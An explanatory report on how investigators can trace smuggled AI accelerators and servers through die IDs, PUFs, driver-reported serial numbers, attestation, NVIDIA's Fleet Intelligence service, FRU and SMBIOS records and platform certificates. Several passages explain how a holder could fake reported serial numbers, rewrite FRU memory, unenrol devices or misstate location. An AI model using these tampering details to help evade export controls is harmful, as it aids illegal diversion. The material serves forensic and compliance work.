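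A chip can be identified even if its pattern varies slightly between readings. Suppose a pattern has 256 bits, and each bit has a 10% chance of differing from the first reading, independently of the others. A later reading of the same chip will differ in about 26 bits, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Two different chips agree only by chance, so their patterns will differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. An examiner could treat anything up to 64 differences as a match. That cut-off is eight standard deviations from both averages, so a mistake is extremely unlikely.

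Ageing narrows the gap because transistors change with use, and some cells that used to settle on 0 will settle on 1. If the chance of a difference rises to 20% per bit, a new reading of the same chip will differ from the first in about 51 bits, and roughly 2% of readings will exceed the cut-off of 64. The examiner can take another reading, or raise the cut-off to 80, which is still six standard deviations below the average for different chips. A stored code doesn't drift like this, although a fuse can occasionally fail.

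A PUF also depends on enrolment: the maker must read the pattern before the chip leaves its control and save it with the chip's records. Without that reading, the maker has nothing to compare a recovered chip with, and the pattern itself contains no lot number or date. A plain ECID is more useful for tracing than an unenrolled PUF, because a maker with good records can use the stored code to find the wafer lot even if it never logged the individual die.

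A PUF also fails to prevent copying if the chip simply outputs its pattern, because a forger could record the pattern and replay it in other software. Designers therefore usually keep the pattern inside the chip and derive a secret key from it, using error correction to remove differences between readings. The chip can then prove that it has the key, and a device certificate can link that key to the maker's records. Semiconductor Engineering notes that these circuits take up silicon area and power and cost too much for many small devices. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in an accelerator.

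### Reading a chip that won't start

Reading an ECID or PUF normally requires power. Some dead accelerators have a fault in the module rather than in the die, and a laboratory with the right equipment might be able to power the package separately and use its test port. The laboratory would probably need the maker's help, because the maker may restrict access to the port or keep its commands confidential.

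If the die has failed, the fuses may still physically hold their states. A laboratory could try to open the package, remove layers of the die and examine the fuses under a microscope. Success would depend on the type of fuse and on knowing where on the die to look. A dead chip cannot produce its PUF pattern, and the transistor mismatches that create the pattern are generally too subtle to photograph.

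Makers could design dies that are easier to identify without power. The patent application *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements* (Fucili, 2019) describes fuses that a tester programs during wafer testing and that remain visible to optical inspection. The company Digitho adds a second exposure with a reprogrammable mask to print a different two-dimensional code on each die. Its chief executive told Semiconductor Engineering that infrared or X-ray equipment can read the code inside a finished package, though opaque layers may block the view. Such methods can help identify an accelerator only if its maker used them during production.

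### What the makers have published

NVIDIA has documented the ECIDs of its Tegra chips in some detail. In addition to the 64-bit layout, NVIDIA (2013) published Linux code that names separate fuses for the vendor, factory, lot, wafer and coordinates.

According to more recent documents for NVIDIA's car chips, software receives less information. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* states that an application receives a 512-bit hash if the system's configuration allows the request. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. *NvSys Structure Changes* states that the hash previously came as four 32-bit values, and that NVIDIA has removed the raw ECID from the fuse values that applications can request.

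An investigator cannot extract a lot number from such a hash, so identifying the chip requires NVIDIA's cooperation. NVIDIA could hash every ECID in its files and look for a match, which would take a computer little time even for millions of dies. However, these documents concern car chips, and the format in a data centre GPU such as the B300 may be different, so an investigator would have to confirm it with NVIDIA.

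Huawei offers a die ID query for its AI accelerators. Its *Interface List* for the Atlas 350, a card from the Ascend 950 generation, has separate commands for the die ID, the electronic label, HBM information and a certificate. The command definitions in Huawei (2026) require the user to specify which type of die ID to return, but they don't describe what the ID contains.

Older Ascend management code, documented on pkg.go.dev, distinguishes two types of die ID. "NDie" exists only on the Ascend 910, while "VDie" can serve as the chip's unique ID. Each can contain up to five values. An investigator could use these values to tell two Ascend chips apart, but would need Huawei's help to find any lot or wafer information in them.

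Other Huawei chips in a server can also have die IDs. openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source server management system, describes a command that returns the die IDs of management and network chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. Its example ID for a management chip has five groups of eight characters, and the Ascend ID also has five values, so the two may share a format. The command goes to the server's management controller, which on some servers still works when the accelerators don't.

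The name "device ID" in AMD's *Identifier Queries* can mislead, because every AMD GPU of the same type returns the same value. To tell devices apart, AMD directs users to the PCI ID, which describes where the GPU is connected inside the computer. The PCI ID is therefore unique only within that machine and would change if someone moved the card. Neither value is a die ID. AMD documents electronic identifiers for its Versal chips, but that doesn't establish what its Instinct accelerators store.

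Google's accelerators, called TPUs, are custom-designed processors, and ECIDs are common in such chips. A TPU die therefore probably has one, but this is an inference from industry practice. Google would have to confirm the ECID's format and whether anyone outside the company can read it. TPUs also use HBM, so their memory stacks should have their own IDs. Those IDs could identify the memory's manufacturer, whose records could confirm that it sold the stacks for use in TPUs.

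## What does a working accelerator report about itself, and can it be trusted?

A working accelerator reports several identifiers as ordinary text. An investigator can read them by running the maker's management software, without a laboratory and usually without the maker's help. Data centre staff use the same values to keep track of their machines. But the text passes through software that the device's holder controls, so a smuggler may be able to change it. Newer accelerators also have a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to fake.

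### The values that NVIDIA's software displays

NVIDIA supplies a program called nvidia-smi with its driver, the software that connects a GPU to the server's operating system. A single nvidia-smi command prints many facts about every GPU in the server.

The serial number is probably the most useful of them for a trace, because it is also printed on the board. NVIDIA's manual for the program describes it as globally unique, unchangeable and identical to the printed number. It identifies the board rather than the GPU, so two GPUs on one board can share it.

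NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for the software library behind nvidia-smi, adds that the serial number is available only on products with an InfoROM, a small memory on the board that keeps configuration data when the power is off. The InfoROM therefore almost certainly holds the serial number, so the number would stay with the original board if a repairer moved the GPU package to another one.

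Shared serial numbers can look like forgeries. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, which covers a monitoring service discussed below, list a bug that produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. The notes don't give the cause, but a GB200 board has two GPUs, so the software may have shown the board's number for both.

The universally unique identifier, or UUID, identifies a single GPU. It consists of "GPU-" followed by 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. NVIDIA says it never changes and doesn't correspond to any label on the board. The manual doesn't explain where the GPU stores it. Since it identifies the GPU and not the board, it probably comes from the die and would stay with the die if someone moved it to another board.

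The UUID isn't printed on a label, so warehouse staff who scan boards before shipping them will record serial numbers but not UUIDs. A UUID can lead to a sale only if NVIDIA, or somebody else who has powered the device, has recorded which serial number it goes with. But software often writes UUIDs into its logs, so a log file from a seized computer could show that a particular GPU was once there, even if the GPU has gone.

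Newer versions of nvidia-smi also show a 64-bit "per device identifier", which NVIDIA guarantees is unique to the GPU. It is the same length as a Tegra chip's ECID, but the two may be different kinds of code.

The other values mostly describe a class of devices. The board part number, which the InfoROM also holds, is the same on every board of one model. The VBIOS version identifies the release of the firmware that starts the GPU. Many boards run the same version, and a firmware update changes it.

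The PCI device ID identifies the kind of device in a slot so that the operating system can load the right driver. Every 80-gigabyte H100 module has the device ID 2330, which follows NVIDIA's company code, 10DE. The PCI bus ID, like the PCI ID on AMD's GPUs, identifies only a position in the server.

| Value | What it identifies | Where it is | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | One board | Almost certainly the InfoROM | The board |
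| UUID | One GPU | Probably the die | Probably the die |
| Per device identifier | One GPU | Probably the die | Probably the die |
| Board part number | A board model | InfoROM | The board |
| VBIOS version | A firmware release | Firmware memory on the board | The board, until the next update |
| PCI device ID | A product | The die and its firmware | Mostly the die |
| PCI bus ID | A position in one server | Nowhere permanent | The slot |

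Some GPUs can also report which server they are in. The manual lists a chassis serial number, a slot number and a tray number. These describe the GPU's current server, which may not be the one it was first sold in.

### A counter that can narrow the dates

According to NVIDIA, a GPU with an InfoROM records the total number of seconds for which a driver has been loaded, which is roughly the time the GPU has spent in a running server. This total can help with a trace even though it isn't an identifier.

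Suppose police seize a GPU on 1 December 2026 and the counter shows 63,072,000 seconds. That is 730 days, so somebody must have been using the GPU by 1 December 2024. Any sale after that date was a resale, and the investigator can look for the first buyer in earlier records. A low total is less informative because the GPU may have spent years in a box.

### AMD and Huawei

AMD's accelerators also have separate identifiers for the board and the chip. On certain server cards, AMD's Linux driver can read a serial number and a product number from a small memory on the board. It also reports a unique ID for the GPU, which stays the same when the card moves to another machine.

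Besides the die ID, Huawei's management software can return an "electronic label". On Huawei's network equipment, this label contains the board's serial number, part number and date of manufacture. The label on an Ascend accelerator probably contains similar information. If so, it identifies the board, while the die ID identifies the chip. The software also has a certificate command, which suggests that at least some of Huawei's accelerators have a cryptographic identity.

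### How someone could change a reported serial number

The serial number that nvidia-smi displays passes from the board through the driver and the library to the program. Someone who controls the server can replace any of this software. The simplest method is to write a program with the same name that prints any number they choose. A more careful forger would replace the library, so that every program using it would show the false number.

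An investigator can defeat these tricks by starting the server from a clean drive with a fresh copy of NVIDIA's software. The investigator can also read the number through the server's management controller, which doesn't depend on the main operating system. The guide *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) explains how to find it in the controllers' web pages, including those of HPE and Lenovo servers. The investigator would need a password for the controller and should also compare the number with the label on the board.

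Neither method would help if the forger had rewritten the InfoROM itself. nvidia-smi can test the InfoROM against a checksum, a short value computed from its contents. A checksum detects accidental damage well, but a forger who knows how to compute it can write a matching one. NVIDIA describes the serial number as unchangeable, which suggests that it tries to protect the memory in other ways.

NVIDIA might still be able to detect a forged InfoROM. If the serial number comes from the board and the UUID from the die, a forger who changed only the serial number would create a pair that doesn't match NVIDIA's production records. A legitimate repair could produce a similar mismatch, so NVIDIA would also have to check its repair records.

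### How a device proves its identity

A device can prove that it holds a private key without revealing that key, because the key is paired with a public key that anyone can have. The device signs data with the private key, which stays inside the device. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use the public key to produce one.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with small numbers. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, take a public key made of the numbers 187 and 7, and a private key of 23. A verifier picks a random number, say 5, and sends it to the device. The device raises it to the power of 23 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 187:

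$$5^{23} \bmod 187 = 180$$

It sends back 180. The verifier then uses the public key to reverse the calculation:

$$180^{7} \bmod 187 = 5$$

The result matches the number the verifier sent, so the device must have the private key, or have made a very lucky guess. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, since 187 is 11 × 17. Real devices use numbers hundreds of digits long or a different kind of mathematics, usually elliptic curves.

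In practice the exchange with a GPU has more steps:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The GPU takes measurements of itself, mainly hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. It signs the nonce and the measurements together with its private key, and returns them with its device certificate.
4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
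5. It checks who signed the certificate. This is usually an intermediate key, which has its own certificate from a key higher up. The chain ends at the maker's root key, whose public half the verifier already has.
6. It asks whether the maker has revoked any of these certificates, and compares the measurements with the values that genuine firmware should produce.

The nonce prevents a forger from replaying a recorded answer, because the next verifier will send a different number. The certificates let a verifier recognise millions of devices while storing only one root key.

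This procedure is called attestation, and NVIDIA describes its own version similarly. The GPU's certificates lead back to an NVIDIA root. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds each VBIOS version, then returns a pass or a fail.

Other companies can run the checks, but they need NVIDIA's data. Intel offers a verifier that can examine the evidence from an NVIDIA GPU locally, using reference values and certificate statuses it gets from NVIDIA. A customs laboratory with a copy of the root key could check the signature by itself, but it would have to ask NVIDIA whether the certificate was still valid.

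### Two standards for device identities

IEEE 802.1AR, an engineering standard, defines what a device identity should contain. The maker installs a private key and a certificate, together called the initial device identifier, which are meant to last for the device's whole life. The certificate normally includes the device's serial number. Because the maker has signed the certificate, that serial number is far better evidence for an investigator than an unsigned number on a screen.

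The standard also lets an owner add a local identifier, with a certificate that the owner issues. The certificate may name the organisation that issued it, which could be an unusually direct lead. But that organisation might be a later owner rather than the first buyer, and a careful seller would delete the certificate before selling.

The other standard, DICE, describes how a chip can derive its keys. The name stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine, and the standard comes from an industry association called the Trusted Computing Group. Each chip has a secret number that only its earliest start-up circuitry can read. When the chip starts, this circuitry combines the secret with a hash of the first firmware that will run:

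$$\text{CDI} = \text{HMAC}(\text{UDS}, H(F))$$

Here UDS is the unique device secret, *F* is the firmware, *H* is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret with other data. The chip derives its keys from the result, called the compound device identifier (CDI). After computing the CDI, the circuitry blocks access to the secret until the next restart.

If someone alters the firmware, *H(F)* changes, and so do the CDI and every key derived from it. The device can no longer produce signatures that match its old certificate. A legitimate update has the same effect, so makers normally derive the long-term identity from a first layer of firmware that they rarely or never change. Otherwise a recovered device might present a different key from the one the maker certified at the factory.

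A maker can use both standards, DICE to produce the key and 802.1AR to set the certificate's format. NVIDIA's description of its attestation service mentions neither, so an investigator would have to ask the company what its certificates contain.

### What does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature proves that something with access to a private key answered the verifier's challenge, and that the maker certified that key. If the maker gives each device its own key and this key has never leaked, the genuine device took part in the exchange.

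However, the device that answers the challenge may not be the one the verifier has in mind. A fake GPU could forward the challenge over a network to a genuine one elsewhere and relay its answer. This may be hard for an online service to detect, but an investigator who has the hardware can rule it out by disconnecting the server from all networks and connecting it only to their own computer.

The signature also doesn't show who bought the device or where it is. A smuggled GPU will answer a challenge as correctly as one in the first buyer's data centre. To trace the signature to a sale, the maker has to look up which device it certified with that key, find that device's serial number, and search its sales records.

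Makers can revoke certificates, so they could also mark the certificate of a GPU that its owner reported stolen. Anyone who later verified the GPU would then learn of the theft. However, revocation is mainly meant for leaked keys and faulty firmware, and a maker might be unwilling to disable a device's attestation over an ownership dispute.

### What Fleet Intelligence reads and verifies

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centre GPUs, uses both reported text and attestation. When NVIDIA announced it in 2025, it described the service as optional and installed by customers themselves. It also said that NVIDIA GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

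The operator installs an open-source program called an agent on each server. The agent reads data from the machine and sends it to NVIDIA, but cannot change any settings. NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* lists what the service can return about a server, including each GPU's serial number, UUID, VBIOS version and chassis serial number, as well as the server's name, public internet address, city, country and coordinates. There is no field for the purchaser.

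Attestation covers only part of this record. Its results show separately whether the nonce matched, the signature was valid and the certificates were in order. They also include the hardware model, the VBIOS version and a field called "ueid", the usual name in attestation standards for a unique device identifier. The serial number appears outside these results, with the data that the agent collects. NVIDIA could look up which serial number belongs to the certified key, but its list of fields doesn't show whether it does.

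Older GPUs get even less verification. NVIDIA offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also monitors the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but it identifies those GPUs from reported text. An investigator who has the hardware may be able to get better evidence, because NVIDIA's software library has functions that request a certificate and a signed report from GPUs as far back as Ampere, the generation before Hopper. These functions don't work on every product.

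### How does the service know where a GPU is?

The operator supplies some of the location data. Each server can have a "compute zone", a label shared by machines in the same place. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, shows that the operator types this label when enrolling the server and can leave it blank. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the service has taken the label directly from the agent since version 1.4.2. An operator in one country could therefore enter the name of a data centre in another.

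The public internet address is better evidence, but an operator can hide it by routing traffic through a computer elsewhere. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports a third method: NVIDIA estimates the location from how long messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. This is reportedly about as accurate as estimating the location from an internet address.

Timing has an advantage over the other methods because the holder cannot make a GPU seem closer than it is. No signal can travel faster than light, so the holder can only delay an answer, which makes the GPU seem further away. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Singapore and Shenzhen are roughly 2,600 kilometres apart, so a message from one to the other and back takes at least 26 milliseconds. A GPU that answered a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds would have to be within 500 kilometres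 of it, and could not be in Shenzhen.

Response time can help verify a GPU's location only if the GPU itself has to sign a fresh challenge within the time limit. If the service only measures how fast the server replies, the operator can have an ordinary computer in Singapore reply in the server's place. PC Guide links the feature to the GPUs' security functions, so NVIDIA may use signed answers, but its article doesn't describe the exchange in enough detail to be sure.

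Since version 1.5, according to NVIDIA's release notes, customers have also been able to request an inventory report that summarizes the results, as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature. An auditor can check that nobody has edited the file since NVIDIA produced it. The signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, so a signed report could still list a false compute zone.

### The November 2026 requirement

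On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. NVIDIA presented the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. It also said it would continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

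The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, where lawmakers wanted answers about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the plan as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

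NVIDIA said more than 100,000 GPUs were covered at the time. That is a small share of the total, since the company reportedly shipped about ten times as many H20s to China in 2024 alone. The new requirement should increase the number considerably, but it applies only to neoclouds. It doesn't cover distributors that resell boxed servers or shell companies that claim to be buying for their own research.

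### Devices that nobody enrols

Fleet Intelligence receives data only from servers whose operators have installed the agent and enrolled it with a token, a code that works like a password. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said the location feature might deter smuggling, but noted that installing the software is optional. A smuggler has no reason to enrol a GPU, and an unenrolled GPU works normally without sending NVIDIA anything.

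A holder can also easily remove an enrolled device from the service. The NVIDIA manual documents a command that deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data. The command has legitimate uses, such as retiring a server, so NVIDIA can't treat every device that leaves as suspicious. A holder can also unplug the machine or erase its drives.

The requirement could still expose some diversion by neoclouds. If NVIDIA knows that a neocloud bought 1,000 GPUs and only 700 appear in the service, it can ask about the other 300. NVIDIA would need a list of what the customer bought, preferably by serial number. Without serial numbers, a neocloud could enrol GPUs from another source to replace the missing ones. NVIDIA might also struggle to tell a diverted GPU from one in storage or awaiting repair.

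Enrolment could also help trace a device that turns up somewhere else. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia enrols a GPU in March, the agent stops reporting in June, and police find the GPU in another country in September. NVIDIA's service would have the serial number, the UUID, the account that enrolled the GPU, and the date of the last contact. That account may not belong to the first buyer, but it belongs to somebody who had the GPU in working order and who may not appear in the sales records.

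Such a record may not last long enough. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, for an early version of the service, gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. If NVIDIA keeps no separate copy, a neocloud that planned to divert its GPUs could get rid of the record sooner by choosing a short period, and even under the default, a GPU that police recovered two years later would probably have no entry left.

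## What do boards, servers and their other parts carry?

A recovered accelerator may no longer work, or its holder may never have enrolled it in a monitoring service. But if it is still in a server, the server has dozens of other numbered parts. Many of these numbers are both printed on a label and stored in a small memory chip, so an investigator can compare the two.

### Labels

Every NVIDIA GPU has a visible sticker with its serial number and a barcode, according to NVIDIA (2023). On a plug-in card, the sticker is on the rear plate near the metal bracket. Its position varies between products, and in an eight-GPU server somebody will usually have to open the case to see it.

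The baseboard under the modules and the chassis around them have serial numbers too. Intel's *Where to Find the Product Code and Serial Number* (2023) describes a typical chassis sticker, which has one barcode for the product code and another for the system's serial number. Someone in a hurry could easily scan the product code by mistake and record only a class identifier. A rack sold as a single product, such as the DGX GB200, presumably has its own serial number, as does each tray inside it.

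Network switches may have labels as well. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* (2026) describes a slide-out tab on the back of the switch that lists the switch's serial number, part number and network identifier. Anyone can read the tab without tools or powering on the switch.

### The memory chip on each board

The electronic copies mostly follow a format from IPMI, a set of rules for managing servers remotely. The *Platform Management FRU Information Storage Definition* (2015), which Intel wrote with Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell, defines the format. FRU stands for "field-replaceable unit", a part that a technician can swap on site. The goal is for every major FRU to have a memory chip from which software can read at least a part or version number, and preferably a serial number.

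The chip can have up to three areas for identifiers:

| Area | What it describes | Main identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | The case | Part number, serial number |
| Board | The board or assembly that holds the chip | Maker, serial number, part number, time of manufacture |
| Product | A part sold separately, or the whole server | Maker, model, serial number, asset tag |

Only one chip in a server should have the chassis area. If that chip also has a product area, the product area describes the whole server as its maker first built it. That makes it the first place to look for the number under which the maker sold the server.

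A single server can therefore have several valid serial numbers. Commvault's *Identify the Node Serial Number* shows output from a machine with a Supermicro chassis and motherboard. The chassis, board and product each have a different serial number, and Commvault uses the product serial to identify the machine. Someone who asks a company about a serial number needs to say whether it came from the chassis, board or product area.

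Accelerator cards can use the same format. Xilinx's *FRU Board Info* reserves 14 characters for the serial number of an Alveo card and nine for its part number.

The time of manufacture is a count of minutes since the start of 1996. For example, NVIDIA's *BMC FRUs* lists a management controller board made at 01:41 on 8 November 2023. That was 10,173 days and 101 minutes after the starting point:

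$$10{,}173 \times 1{,}440 + 101 = 14{,}649{,}221$$

In hexadecimal this is DF8785, which the chip stores in reverse order as the three bytes 85 87 DF. Three bytes can count only to 16,777,215, so the field will reach its limit on 24 November 2027. A board made later might have no date, or one that appears to be from 1996.

The same board's serial number, MT2345300006, also seems to contain a date. The digits 2345 would mean week 45 of 2023, which included 8 November. "MT" probably stands for Mellanox Technologies, a network company that NVIDIA bought. The sample serial number in NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField, a network card with its own processor, starts with MT2421, which would mean week 21 of 2024. If NVIDIA confirmed this pattern, an investigator could get an approximate date from a label alone.

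### Copies in the system firmware

When a server starts, its firmware prepares a table that describes the hardware to the operating system. The *SMBIOS Reference Specification*, published by the industry standards body DMTF, defines the table's format. The table has fields for the serial numbers of the system, the baseboards, the chassis and each processor, and for a 128-bit UUID for the system. Ordinary inventory software collects these values, so a company may still have them long after it has sold the servers.

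Makers don't always fill in the fields. A *dmidecode* listing from a Supermicro server on OpenBenchmarking has "0123456789" as the system version and "Base Board Asset Tag" as the asset tag. The product configuration field still contains the factory's reminder to fill it in. Many unrelated servers may have the same placeholders, so a match between them is no evidence that the servers are connected.

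The SKU number identifies a configuration that the maker sells, such as one combination of processors and memory. It does not identify a purchase, although DMTF mentions that people sometimes call it a "purchase order number". A duplicate chassis serial number can also mislead, because DMTF requires separate servers in a shared chassis to report the same one.

### Redfish

Redfish is a newer management standard, also from DMTF. Software sends a request to the baseboard management controller over a web connection and receives labeled values as text. Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* describes a request that returns the board serial number of an AI accelerator module. DMTF's sample power supply record has a serial number, a part number and a separate part number for ordering a spare.

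NVIDIA's guide to finding serial numbers includes a sample Redfish record for an accelerator baseboard. The record has one part number for the board, a different one for the finished product, and an empty entry for the chassis. The chassis entry is presumably empty because NVIDIA sells these baseboards to companies that provide their own chassis. The product number is probably the one in NVIDIA's sales records, but an investigator should copy both part numbers.

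Identifier records are uneven across a server's parts. In Supermicro's *Device Management*, the sample record for a network card has blank serial and part numbers, although it also lists the card as disabled. Lenovo's *System Information* describes separate records for an enclosure's chassis, its power supplies and two of its internal boards. The standard IPMI command displays only one board's data, so an investigator who runs only that command may miss most of the identifiers in the machine.

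### Who can change these values?

Anyone with an administrator's password for the management controller can probably rewrite some of these identifiers. IPMI has commands to read and write FRU memory, and the ipmitool program can change a product serial number with a one-line command.

Repairers need to be able to rewrite serial numbers. Intel requires customers who replace the main board in one of its data centre systems to copy the old product code and serial number to the new board, so that support staff will still recognise the system. The product serial number can therefore be older than the board that stores it. Intel's sample commands change only the product area, so the board area should still have the new board's own serial number and date.

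Each area ends with a checksum, a byte chosen so that all the area's bytes sum to a multiple of 256, and a forger can recalculate this byte instantly.

Redfish is stricter about serial numbers. A 2016 definition of the Redfish chassis record, in a copy hosted by Code Climate, makes the serial number read-only but lets users write the asset tag. This restriction applies only to changes made through Redfish. If the controller takes the serial number from FRU memory, someone may still be able to change it through IPMI.

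The asset tag is meant for the owner. HPE's *Computersystem resource definitions of iLO 6 v1.69* describes it as a user-definable tag for inventory and similar purposes. An owner might enter a company abbreviation, a site code or a number from its accounts, any of which could lead to the owner without the manufacturer's help. But the tag may come from a later owner, as may a certificate that an owner adds to a device.

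### Network addresses

Every Ethernet port has a 48-bit MAC address, which software displays as six pairs of hexadecimal digits. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the 802.1AR standard, assigns address prefixes to manufacturers. A standard prefix is 24 bits long and leaves 24 bits for the manufacturer to number its ports, enough for 16,777,216 (2²⁴) addresses. The IEEE also assigns longer prefixes, which leave fewer addresses.

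The MAC address prefix 00:02:C9 belongs to Mellanox. Anyone can look this up in the IEEE's public list, but only the manufacturer can say which card received a particular address. InfiniBand is a type of network common in AI clusters. It uses 64-bit identifiers called GUIDs, which normally also start with a manufacturer's prefix.

A manufacturer should use each MAC address only once, but software can make a port use a different one. The original normally remains in the card's memory. One bit in the first pair of digits shows whether an address was assigned or chosen locally, so an address that begins with 02 doesn't come from an IEEE prefix.

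Network addresses are useful partly because other machines record them. A data centre's switches and address servers may log the MAC address of every port that connects to them. If investigators already suspect a company, they can search its logs for the recovered card's address. A match would show that a device used that address on the company's network, and that device was probably the card.

### Memory modules, drives and smaller parts

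A memory module has a small chip that stores a description of the module for the server to read. The chip also stores the manufacturer, a factory code, the year and week of production and a 32-bit serial number. An investigator should copy all of these fields, not only the serial number.

A drive reports its model and serial number to the operating system, and both are usually on its label. It also counts the hours it has been powered on, much as an NVIDIA GPU counts the seconds its driver has been loaded. If a drive has logged three years of use and the GPUs in the same server only six months, they have probably not been together the whole time.

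A company other than the server builder often makes the power supply, so the supply may have its own FRU chip with a product area. That company can look up the supply's serial number, but its records will often lead only to the server builder.

An optical transceiver is a plug-in part that converts a network port's electrical signals into light for a fibre cable. Its memory holds a vendor name, part number, serial number and date code. Resellers sometimes rewrite this memory to make a switch accept another brand's transceiver, so the vendor name may not be the manufacturer's. The transceiver's label can help to identify who made it.

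Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores cryptographic keys. Nuvoton, which makes TPMs, installs a signed certificate in each one during manufacturing. The certificate is strong evidence of which TPM is in the server, but the chip's maker may know only which board manufacturer bought it.

### Counting the parts in one server

The DGX H100, an older relative of the DGX B300, is a good example because NVIDIA lists its memory modules as well as its larger parts. These are the parts likely to have their own serial numbers:

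| Part | Number | Where to find an identifier | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU modules | 8 | Label, board memory | NVIDIA |
| Main processors | 2 | Package mark, possibly SMBIOS | Intel |
| Memory modules | 32 | Label, chip on the module | The module's maker |
| Drives | 10 | Label, drive firmware | The drive's maker |
| Network cards | 10 | Label, card memory | NVIDIA |
| Power supplies | 6 | Label, often a FRU chip | NVIDIA or the supply's maker |
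| Total | 68 | | |

The chassis, the motherboard, the GPU baseboard and the TPM bring the total to 72. NVIDIA combines eight of the ten network cards into two modules of four, so the total falls to 66 if the modules have serial numbers but the cards inside them don't.

The server also carries network addresses. With the optional management card, it has 16 network ports, including the management controller's own, and each should have at least one address.

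Some of these numbers are more useful than others. If the 32 memory modules arrived at the factory in the same delivery, all 32 serial numbers lead to one sale, by the memory company to the server's producer. To trace the device past that sale, the investigator needs a record of which modules went into which server.

### Comparing a server with its as-built record

An as-built record is a manufacturer's list of the serialised parts it installed in one finished system. A server builder has good reason to keep one because it helps with warranty claims and recalls. With such a record, any part whose serial number is still readable can identify the server.

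Suppose police recover a DGX H100 with no label on the chassis, and somebody has erased the system serial number from its memory. An investigator reads the 68 serial numbers in the table and sends them to the manufacturer. The manufacturer finds 65 of them in its record for one server, which it sold to a distributor in March 2024. The other three belong to a GPU, a drive and a power supply. So many matches are very unlikely unless most of the machine came from that server, so the trace can continue with the distributor.

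If the record is correct, the three mismatches show that someone has replaced those parts, but not why. The drive may have failed, or its owner may have destroyed it to protect the data. A technician may have replaced a faulty GPU, or someone may have sold the original and put in another.

Service records can sometimes explain the difference. NVIDIA (2025) lists the parts of a DGX H100 that customers can replace, which include power supplies, fans, drives, memory modules, some network cards and the TPM. Customers must request a return number from NVIDIA for a faulty part and use only the replacement NVIDIA supplies. If the customer followed these rules, NVIDIA should have a record of the exchange and of who requested it, though that customer may be a later owner.

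GPUs aren't on the list, so an unexplained GPU in a DGX H100 calls for more questions than an unexplained fan. But swapping a GPU doesn't take rare equipment. Dell's instructions for replacing a single H100 in one of its servers involve removing the GPU tray, lifting off its cover and loosening screws with an ordinary Torx driver.

The pattern of mismatches can also point to a second server. If the motherboard, drives and power supplies match one record and all eight GPUs match another, someone has probably moved a complete GPU tray between machines. The GPUs and the rest of the server may then have different first buyers, so the investigator has to trace both.

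### Platform certificates

A manufacturer can sign its parts list so that others can check it. The Trusted Computing Group publishes a standard for this, the platform certificate, which it last revised in January 2026. The certificate can list each component's maker, model and serial number, as well as the MAC addresses of network adapters. The server's manufacturer usually issues the first certificate.

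Trusted Computing Group's *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024) explains that the certificate also refers to the server's TPM. To check a server, the verifier authenticates the TPM, confirms that the certificate refers to it, checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, and compares its list of parts with those in the machine. A forger can edit a serial number in FRU memory, but editing the signed list would invalidate the signature. The comparison still relies on what the parts report, so the labels are worth checking too.

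Replacing the TPM breaks the link between the server and its certificate. Since customers can replace the TPM in a DGX H100, a broken link doesn't prove tampering. An investigator could still compare the server's other parts with the rest of the list.

A system integrator or reseller that changes the server can issue a "delta" certificate to record the changes. The standard's main components don't include the buyer's name, but a delta certificate does name its issuer. If the issuer is a reseller, an investigator could contact a company that handled the server after it left the factory, instead of tracing the server's sales from the manufacturer onward.

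Many older servers probably have no platform certificate. In a 2020 post to a mailing list for TPM developers, *Re: some questions about Identity*, Andreas Fuchs of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT wrote that TPM certificates were typically available but platform certificates typically were not.

### When an ordinary part gives the better lead

NVIDIA's records for an accelerator might lead only to a server builder that has closed, or that never recorded which modules it put in which server. A cheaper part of the same machine may have reached the data centre by a different route, which might still be traceable.

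Transceivers are the most promising parts to trace, at least in NVIDIA's own servers. NVIDIA ships the DGX H100 and DGX B300 without network cables or adapters, so customers buy them separately. Whoever ordered the transceivers was probably setting up the server for use, and may well have been the end user. The transceiver seller's invoice could name that company even if the GPUs passed through three distributors.

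Later upgrades create separate sales too. The owner of a DGX B300 can expand its memory on site with modules bought from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA recorded the modules' serial numbers, those numbers would identify whoever placed the order. That buyer might be an end user NVIDIA didn't know about when it sold the server to a reseller.

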